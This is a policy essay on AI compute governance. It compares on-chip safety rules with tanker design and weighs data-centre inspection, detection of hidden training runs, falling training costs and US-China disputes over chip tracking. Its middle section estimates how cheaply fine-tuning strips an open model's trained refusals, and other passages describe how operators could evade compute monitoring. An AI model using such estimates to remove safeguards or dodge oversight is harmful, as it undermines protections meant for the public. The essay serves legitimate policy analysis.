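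### How far a chip resembles a tanker

Like tankers, advanced chips are built in few places, which makes their production easier to supervise. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and Ansari lists only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of the most advanced ones. An inspector could check a chip's design before production, and removing a circuit from the finished chip would be about as hard as removing a tank from a ship.

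A segregated tank on an oil tanker keeps oil and water apart because of its shape. It needs no key, update or permission, and its builder cannot change it once the ship is at sea. Most proposed chip controls instead depend on firmware, and whoever can sign that firmware can change it. A mistaken release like the one that weakened Nvidia's mining limiter, or a government order to the manufacturer, could remove a safety rule from every chip that installed the update.

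Designers could avoid this by fixing the rule permanently in the circuits, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it or adapt it to new kinds of model. Petrie and colleagues chose updatable rules for this reason. Requiring several governments to sign each update would protect against one careless or corrupt signer, but would also delay urgent repairs. Shipyards never had to choose between fixed and updatable rules, because a ballast tank serves the same purpose for the life of the ship.

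## Could oversight of data centres and computing capacity replace rules inside the chip?

AI chips sit in data centres, use a great deal of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Governments could therefore apply a safety standard to the data centres and suppliers instead of the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, and firms that rent out computing capacity would check their customers. This approach requires no changes to the chips, so it could cover the millions already in use.

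### What inspectors could learn at a known site

The basic tool is a register of the owner and address of each advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can work together as one large one.

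To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors could repeat some of the work. The company would log each job's program, data and result. Inspectors would choose some jobs at random and rerun parts of them on machines that both sides trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate. As with attested records, inspectors would also check for missing work by comparing the log with the total work the chips did, which they could estimate from power meter readings.

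Re-running training could also help enforce a rule against dangerous material in training data. If inspectors repeat a stretch of training with the declared data and get the same weights, the model learned from that data during that stretch. They could then search the data for forbidden material.

Network taps would add a second record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. The inspectors can later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to them. If a share *p* of the company's records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

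1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. An optical splitter lets the company see everything that reaches the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in several months. The taps would catch the results of hidden work on their way out, but not the work itself.

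Such records would help enforce a rule that a closed model must run with a particular screening program. Inspectors could rerun a sample of past requests through the approved model and program, and compare the answers with those the company sent out. But a model can give slightly different answers to the same request, which leaves some room for cheating.

None of this is ready to withstand a determined government. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three measures, and its author would want at least one of them before trusting checks on a site that is supposed only to run models. One is proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation. The author knows of no prototype that achieves any of the three. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training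 from routine readings of how hard a chip is working. Their program was right 98.2 per cent of the time across all the jobs, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest unexpected ones, some of which the team had disguised.

Inspectors could fall back on whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates these as the most readily available methods, because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness is harder to judge, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

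Cloud providers can check who their customers are, but a customer may split a job among several of them to stay below each one's reporting threshold. Ansari compares this to breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a customer could divide a run of 5 × 10²⁵ among six providers, and none would have to report it. The providers would need to pool their records to detect the split.

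### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by three tasks that governments have to carry out: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals focus mostly on monitored sites.

Keeping a monitored site compliant is the easiest task, because inspectors who cannot tell what the chips are doing can have the operator switch them off and check that they stay off. Lowering the limit on computation makes monitoring more expensive, since more sites need inspectors, but it does not make each chip harder to watch.

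New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies are involved in making them. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. Inspectors could record every chip from the factory to the data centre. If they lost track, governments could halt production at the factory concerned. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that building a secret factory for leading chips will remain infeasible in the coming years.

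Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15 per cent of them, or about 3 million, and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search could locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips that it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That many could fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips or 62,500 clusters of 16.

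Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres that use at least as much power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
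| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

To find the smallest data centres, investigators would also have to rule out ordinary businesses that run day and night, such as cold stores, and the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may see more.

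These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. An owner could build underground, or generate power on the premises to keep the site out of the electricity company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Staff may report hidden sites that satellites miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips. These methods also become less effective as sites get smaller. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent if 200 people know about the site, but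 5 per cent if only five do.

This is why, as the compute needed for a dangerous act falls, the search for hidden capacity fails before the other two tasks. Inspectors at a known site have the same chips to check whatever the compute limit is, while a lower limit means searchers have more places to look, each more like an ordinary building. But governments would have to complete the search only once if they tracked every new chip from then on.

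### Training a model and running it

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) argues that governments can restrain the training of dangerous models far more easily than their use. He writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how large the difference is. It was the largest open-weight model when it came out, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates its release to 23 April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 1.6 trillion weights, of which the model uses 49 billion for each token, and more than 32 trillion tokens of training text. DeepSeek's total is not public in a form that outsiders can check, but a standard rule gives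 a reasonable estimate. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and in practice developers get perhaps 30 per cent of that. At this rate the run takes 181,000 chip-days, or about 2,000 chips for 90 days. Those chips would draw about 2 megawatts, so satellites might well miss the site. The estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and training after the main run, so the whole project needed considerably more computing.

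Running the finished model mostly requires enough memory. DeepSeek stores most of the weights at half a byte each, for a total of about 800 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold both the weights and the working data. They draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home.

| Task | H100 chips | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model once | 2,000 | 90 days |
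| Run it | 16 | As long as the owner likes |
| Undo its trained refusals | 16 or somewhat more | Hours |
| Restore a subject filtered from its training data | 16 or somewhat more | Three to five weeks |

The last two rows are rough estimates. Altering a model also needs more memory than running it. For refusals, the few hundred training steps that have defeated the best defences use about 4,000 examples, which at 500 tokens each is one sixteen-millionth of the text in the original training. The figure for filtered subjects scales up the very uncertain price of $16,000 to $26,000 for a model with a trillion weights, and assumes that the user already has suitable text.

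Oversight of large sites can therefore cover how developers create a model like this one, but not what people do with it after publication, and no practical limit on training would help much with that. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on training. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would have stopped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The others ban runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, and the model's training used just under 10²⁵. The strictest proposal also limits later training to 10²³ operations, but undoing the model's refusals takes about 170,000 times fewer.

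The same proposal would require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so a 16-chip cluster running DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be right at the threshold. Someone could also stay well below it by running the model on eight H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Barnett suggests, for a different purpose, a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would close this loophole. But DeepSeek published a smaller model alongside V4-Pro, called V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights and can run on two or three H100s. A limit low enough to cover a cluster that can run V4-Flash would also cover the machines of university departments and small firms.

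A government also cannot undo a model's creation. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved files, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. Even a developer that deleted a model could not prove it to a rival state. Barnett concludes that never training a dangerous model would be far cheaper than containing one.

### How fast the compute needed falls

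Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a computing limit that is adequate today will gradually stop covering equally capable models. Barnett puts the yearly reduction at a factor of 3 to 60, and a limit would become outdated much faster at the high end of that range than at the low end.

The lower figures come from comparing how well models predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more sources that roughly agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and an analysis of open models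 found about threefold.

Estimates from the scores of finished models run higher. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), one such study puts the gain at about six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this method could turn a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart into an improvement of 5¹² times a year. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of a widely used index, it measures how fast the least training compute used to reach that level fell, then averages the results with weights the author chose by judgement.

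A reader who replied to the LessWrong version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, called 60× too high because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. The reader also thought 3× was too low because the comparisons of text prediction leave out later training and training on a stronger model's answers. A hidden laboratory could train on a published model's answers, so the higher estimates may describe its position better.

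The table applies these rates to the estimated 2,000 chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It shows how long it would take before a model of the same ability needed only 100 H100s for 90 days, few enough to fit in a container, or only 16, the threshold for monitoring in the strictest proposal.

| Rate at which the compute needed falls | Until 100 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
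| Halves every 14.3 months | 5.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Halves every 8.4 months | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 6 times a year | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 times a year | 9 months | 14 months |

These times may be too short for small clusters, because many improvements help only in large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis that attributes a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to such improvements. Because the gains multiply, improvements that work at any scale account for a factor of only about 2.6, or 9 per cent a year. At that rate, the fall to 100 chips would take more than 30 years. But 100 H100s can do nearly 5 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so many of the large-scale improvements would probably work at that size.

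The table also covers only one model's abilities. Nobody knows which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to matter, or how much computation those abilities would require, so governments could not use measurements to set the limit. Barnett recommends acting early for this reason.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer who wants to avoid detection could also split the training across several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, in which one organisation links several of its own clusters, and decentralised training, in which a community of contributors pools its chips over the internet.

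The obstacle to training a model across many sites is communication. The chips in a training run normally share their adjustments to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site take up to 500 steps before it shares a compressed version of its changes. This makes the result slightly worse, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation.

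By that trend, somebody who put 100 chips in each container would need about 40 containers, or 4,000 chips, to match 2,000 chips in one building. Satellites would find none of the containers, but the owner would still have to obtain 4,000 unregistered chips, which is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Kryś and colleagues likewise think export controls would remain relevant.

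Decentralised training is a more distant threat. The largest runs that Epoch AI found used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of 2025 but only 16 to 160 times less than the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scale of such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. The largest active network could in theory deliver DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in about four months, but it was training a model with 72 billion weights, and one with 1.6 trillion would put far more strain on its members' connections. Epoch AI does not expect decentralised runs to catch up with the frontier this decade, although it thinks their models may not be far behind in ability. A project that recruits strangers online can hardly stay secret, but governments might struggle to stop one with members in 50 countries.

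The companies with the largest budgets have less reason to scatter their chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts. Inspectors could easily find either kind of site.

### Which rules could rest on this oversight

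For leading developers, oversight of data centres could achieve most of what the chip mechanisms are meant to achieve, and sooner. Inspectors could check that a developer had filtered its training data or tested a model before publishing it, and that a hosted model still ran with its safeguards. These checks would not depend on firmware that a mistaken update could weaken. A developer selling a closed model to millions of people needs large data centres to serve them, so it would face inspection repeatedly, as a tanker owner does.

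For chips outside the known sites, though, a function in the chip could help. Barnett recommends that new chips report their location continuously and stop working if they cannot, which would keep the register up to date between inspections. This requires much less of the hardware than recognising an altered model.

Like the chip rules, oversight of data centres and computing capacity fails for altered copies of published models, because it has to exempt small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities.

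Governments could narrow the exemption by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers to cloud providers, as Barnett suggests. Providers would then be gatekeepers for running models as well as training them. But this would disadvantage a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, and small buyers would still have the chips they already own.

To stop the compute needed for training from falling, governments would have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks they would need some such restriction to hold back AI development for more than a few months, and suggests that inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work. Because the rule would cover what people do, inspectors would have no object, such as a tank or chip, to examine. A state could break the rule with a few dozen scientists in an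 office, which its rivals would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

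## Would rival states adopt the same hardware standard?

Barnett recommends that new chips continuously report their location, but this would do little good if the state that inspectors most want to watch buys its chips elsewhere. A tanker owner in any country could order segregated tanks, and tankers that had them could enter every port. But American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the Chinese government suspects that a control built into them would serve the United States. A hardware standard therefore has to be both hard to remove and acceptable to buyers who expect the seller to use it against them.

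### Leverage from a few suppliers

A shared standard seems feasible partly because few firms would have to adopt it. If ASML, TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and the companies that design the chips all required a feature, most buyers would get it whether or not their governments had signed a treaty.

Nvidia has begun to use this kind of power. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some specialist AI data centres outside the United States, known as neoclouds, to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia has disclosed no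 enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and it will become a gatekeeper only when it refuses to supply a customer that fails the check.

Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Match Act, an American bill that would push allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. The main targets are the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of an American policy.

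Pressure persuades a state to adopt a standard only if adopting it ends the pressure. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because a country could escape it by joining the treaty. The United States withholds its best chips from China regardless of what China agrees to, so it has little left to threaten. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the new laws would stop future presidents from bargaining such limits away. They would also make it harder for a president to offer chips in return for a safety agreement.

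### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security controls. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

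The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its products had back doors and said there was no such thing as a good secret back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports chip tracking, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." But in the same week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that American officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better.

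China's suspicion of the H20 had a basis in American proposals, even if it had none in the chip itself. Reuters had reported months earlier that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, wanted regulators to require chip tracking and to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up.

Even an honest denial would not settle the matter for a Chinese buyer, because Nvidia's protected chips start only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The buyer would have to trust every later version too, and a government could order the company to change it. Nvidia's accounts of what is technically possible have also reportedly varied. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating chips would take entirely new technology, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), citing an investigation by the news site Semafor. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately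 that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted communications but let law enforcement read them, and abandoned it after a fierce backlash. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that comparing location software to the Clipper Chip is unfair because the software needs no new hardware, reads no data and leaves the company in charge of the process. This is a good answer to Americans worried about privacy, but it does little to address the Chinese government's concern about who controls the company.

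### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is meant to stop chips that American companies sell legally abroad from ending up in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, leaders had not published the final text and both chambers still had to vote, although Eastland notes that the defence bill has passed every year for half a century.

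The original bill was a technology standard in the strict sense. The 2025 Senate text, published by the US Congress, would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days of becoming law. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a looser version for the House defence bill. It gives the Commerce Department a year to write the final rule and accepts several ways to comply:

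- regular audits or inventories where the buyer keeps the chips
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark

A company could therefore comply without any new feature in the chip. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations and that the Act now calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the June text is probably a good guide to the Act. Infobae, summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that timed location checks are the hardest option to evade. It also cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are the cheapest, so some companies may choose them anyway.

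The June text of the Act says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is narrower than the ban on kill switches that the Action Fund describes, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. A Chinese buyer could conclude that Congress had not ordered a kill switch, but could not rule out the United States adding one later.

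Foster's plans give such a buyer more reason to worry. As Infobae points out, the current Act would help find a diverted chip but could not disable it. Next year Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. His party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, so the proposal has a better chance than it had in 2025. The law would make export controls much harder to evade, but it would also confirm the fears of any state worried about remote shutdown.

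### A standard that denies and a standard that both sides accept

The Act would not influence China the way the tanker rule influenced shipowners. A shipowner could enter the port by fitting the tanks, but a Chinese company cannot get the chips by complying, because the Act's purpose is to keep the chips away from it. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, so Americans would not be bound by the rule they set for others. The Act covers who has the chips, not whether the models running on them have safeguards. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Act and its two companion bills as an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

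Countries other than China have more to gain from adopting the standard. According to a draft of the bill published by the House Rules Committee (2025), verification was expected to allow larger and faster shipments to foreign partners. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced limits on sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, as The Standard reports. For a data centre in Malaysia, proof of where its chips are could become as valuable as segregated tanks were to a tanker owner. Adoption could become self-sustaining among such countries even if China stays outside.

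A standard that both rivals could accept would have to apply the same rules in American and Chinese data centres and stop either side from changing them alone. It would also have to reward compliance, for example with access to the other side's market. In the ten-state example, a state loses 5 by complying and gains 1 for every other state that complies. Suppose that two of the ten are rivals of the other eight and fear hidden controls so much that they would each lose 12 by using the eight's chips. Even if every other state complied, each rival would gain only 9 by joining and end up 3 behind, so both stay out. The other eight can still sustain the standard, since each gains 7 from the rest and ends up 2 ahead.

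The two rivals could instead build chips to their own standard at a cost of 5. What they gain then depends on how far each group recognises the other's checks:

| Arrangement | Result for each of the eight | Result for each of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eight use their standard and the two stay out | 2 | 0 |
| Two standards, and neither group recognises the other's checks | 2 | −4 |
| Two standards, and each group grants the other half the usual access | 3 | 0 |
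| Two standards with full recognition | 4 | 4 |
| One jointly designed standard that costs every state 6 | 3 | 3 |

If each group fully recognizes the other's standard, every state gains as much as it would under a universal standard, and none has to trust a rival's chips. The smaller group needs at least half the usual access before a standard of its own is worthwhile. A joint design also works, but the eight would prefer it to going alone only if it reduced their payoff by less than 7. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the weak point of recognition, which is that each group has to believe the other's checks are real.

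### Chips from another supply

China's ability to refuse a foreign standard depends on what else its companies can buy. In January 2026 the government let three of the largest companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, while trying to promote domestic chips, according to the Washington Examiner. By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Chinese and American policies now both favour Chinese chipmakers, which the Business Times calls the strongest surviving argument against the American restrictions. These policies give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected home market in which to grow and improve its products. In September 2025 Huawei announced a three-year plan for new AI chips with memory of its own design, which would reduce the leverage of foreign memory makers. Chinese factories still lack ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

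How much remote control a buyer will accept depends on how good the alternative is. In this illustration, controlled foreign chips are worth *V* a year to a state, and domestic chips at the same price are worth a share *h* of that. If a rival shuts the foreign chips down, the state loses *D*. It buys the foreign chips only if it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is at most

(1 − *h*)*V*/*D*

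If *V* is 100 and *D* is 1,000, a state whose domestic chips are half as useful would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent a year. If its chips are 90 per cent as useful, the limit falls to 1 per cent. As Chinese chips improve, a foreign supplier can therefore build in less control without losing the sale, provided that its own government allows the sale. Armed forces would put *D* far higher and might refuse foreign chips at almost any risk.

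Leading Chinese developers still seem to want Nvidia's chips. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of several Chinese models for traces of the chips that trained them. DePue concluded that models such as DeepSeek's V4 were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The traces do not show where the chips were, and Chinese companies may have rented them legally in Malaysia.

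Smuggling weakens the suppliers' leverage too. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The Action Fund cites a far lower figure of 140,000 for 2024, so neither number deserves much weight. In October 2026 Nvidia dismissed the known diversion as insignificant. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If the higher estimate is right and the chips are about as fast as H100s, they could fill 1,000 clusters as large as the one DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run would have needed.

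### Hardware that both sides can inspect

Petrie and colleagues propose to overcome this distrust with a guarantee processor whose design is fully open to inspection. Every state that relied on it could also monitor the factories and suppliers until it was satisfied. The sensors that disable a chip when somebody opens its enclosure would work independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely, which would address one possible kill switch.

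The firmware creates another. To keep chips secure and their rules up to date, the guarantee processor could stop any chip that had not installed a recent update, perhaps every three months. Whoever can withhold the update can then stop the chips. Suppose five states share control of the signatures:

| Signatures needed | If firmware expires | If firmware never expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five | Any three states can stop every chip by refusing to sign | Any three states can block a repair, but no refusal stops a chip |
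| All five | Any one state can stop every chip | Any one state can block a repair, but no refusal stops a chip |

If three of the five signatures were enough, three states could also impose rules that the other two opposed. A state that refused to sign would stop its own chips as well, which should make it hesitate. But a state with a large stock of uncontrolled chips would lose much less, so the threat of refusing would be most useful to the state that had evaded the standard most. Rivals would probably accept firmware that never expires more easily, but old faults would then remain on any chip whose owner declined the repair.

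An open design also does not prove that a finished chip matches it. Buyers could take apart a random sample of delivered chips. If a supplier had altered 1 per cent of a shipment, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time. Nvidia's GB300 processors cost about $45,000 each, based on Bloomberg's figures for one shipment, as relayed by Freedom Bunker. At that price the sample would cost $13.5 million, or 0.3 per cent of an order for 100,000. Recognising the alteration among billions of transistors would be harder, and the inspectors would need to be as skilled as the engineers who hid it. The factory's location matters too, because TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

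Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is partly open in this way. Customers can read the code of the program it installs on their servers, but the program sends its readings to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A foreign government could check what data the program sends but not what Nvidia does with it. Sending the readings to a body run by several states would be a small, cheap test of joint control, long before anyone manufactures a guarantee processor.

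Petrie and colleagues also suggest a reason for a state with weaker models to join. The leading developer could place its best model, encrypted, on protected chips in the other state, which could then use it privately and permanently. The other state would gain something directly, beyond a general promise of safety. But the developer's most valuable file would then be in a rival's territory, where state laboratories could attack the chips' enclosures for years. Developers are unlikely to accept this until the enclosures have withstood such attacks.

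### Three outcomes

Rival states would adopt one shared standard only if they needed the same few suppliers and the suppliers' governments offered chips to any state that adopted it, including rivals. Both sides would also have to be satisfied with the arrangements for joint control of updates and inspection of the factories. American policy is moving away from offering chips to rivals, and Chinese policy is moving away from reliance on foreign suppliers. A serious accident that frightened both governments might reverse this, but they would then want a standard within months, and Petrie and Aarne expect guarantee processors to take years.

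**Two standards with mutual recognition** become more likely as Chinese chips improve, because each side could then control its own hardware. Neither would trust a signature from a chip the other had designed, so recognition would depend on checks from outside the chip, such as counting chips by serial number, inspecting data centres and recording network traffic. Ports already do something similar when they accept another country's certificate but still inspect the ship. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves limited room for this, since the Commerce Department may accept statements from a non-American company it considers reliable.

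Evasion through uncontrolled chips requires no agreement and is closest to what is happening now. Smuggled chips, old chips and chips from makers outside the standard all raise *f*, the share of the standard's benefits that a state can get without adopting it. If all ten states comply, the standard could survive until *f* passes 4/9. If only the eight comply, it fails at 2/7, or about 0.29, because each member has less to lose by leaving. The June text provides for this kind of collapse. The Commerce Secretary may waive the rules, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if enough foreign chips outside the rules are available and the rules place an undue burden on American companies.
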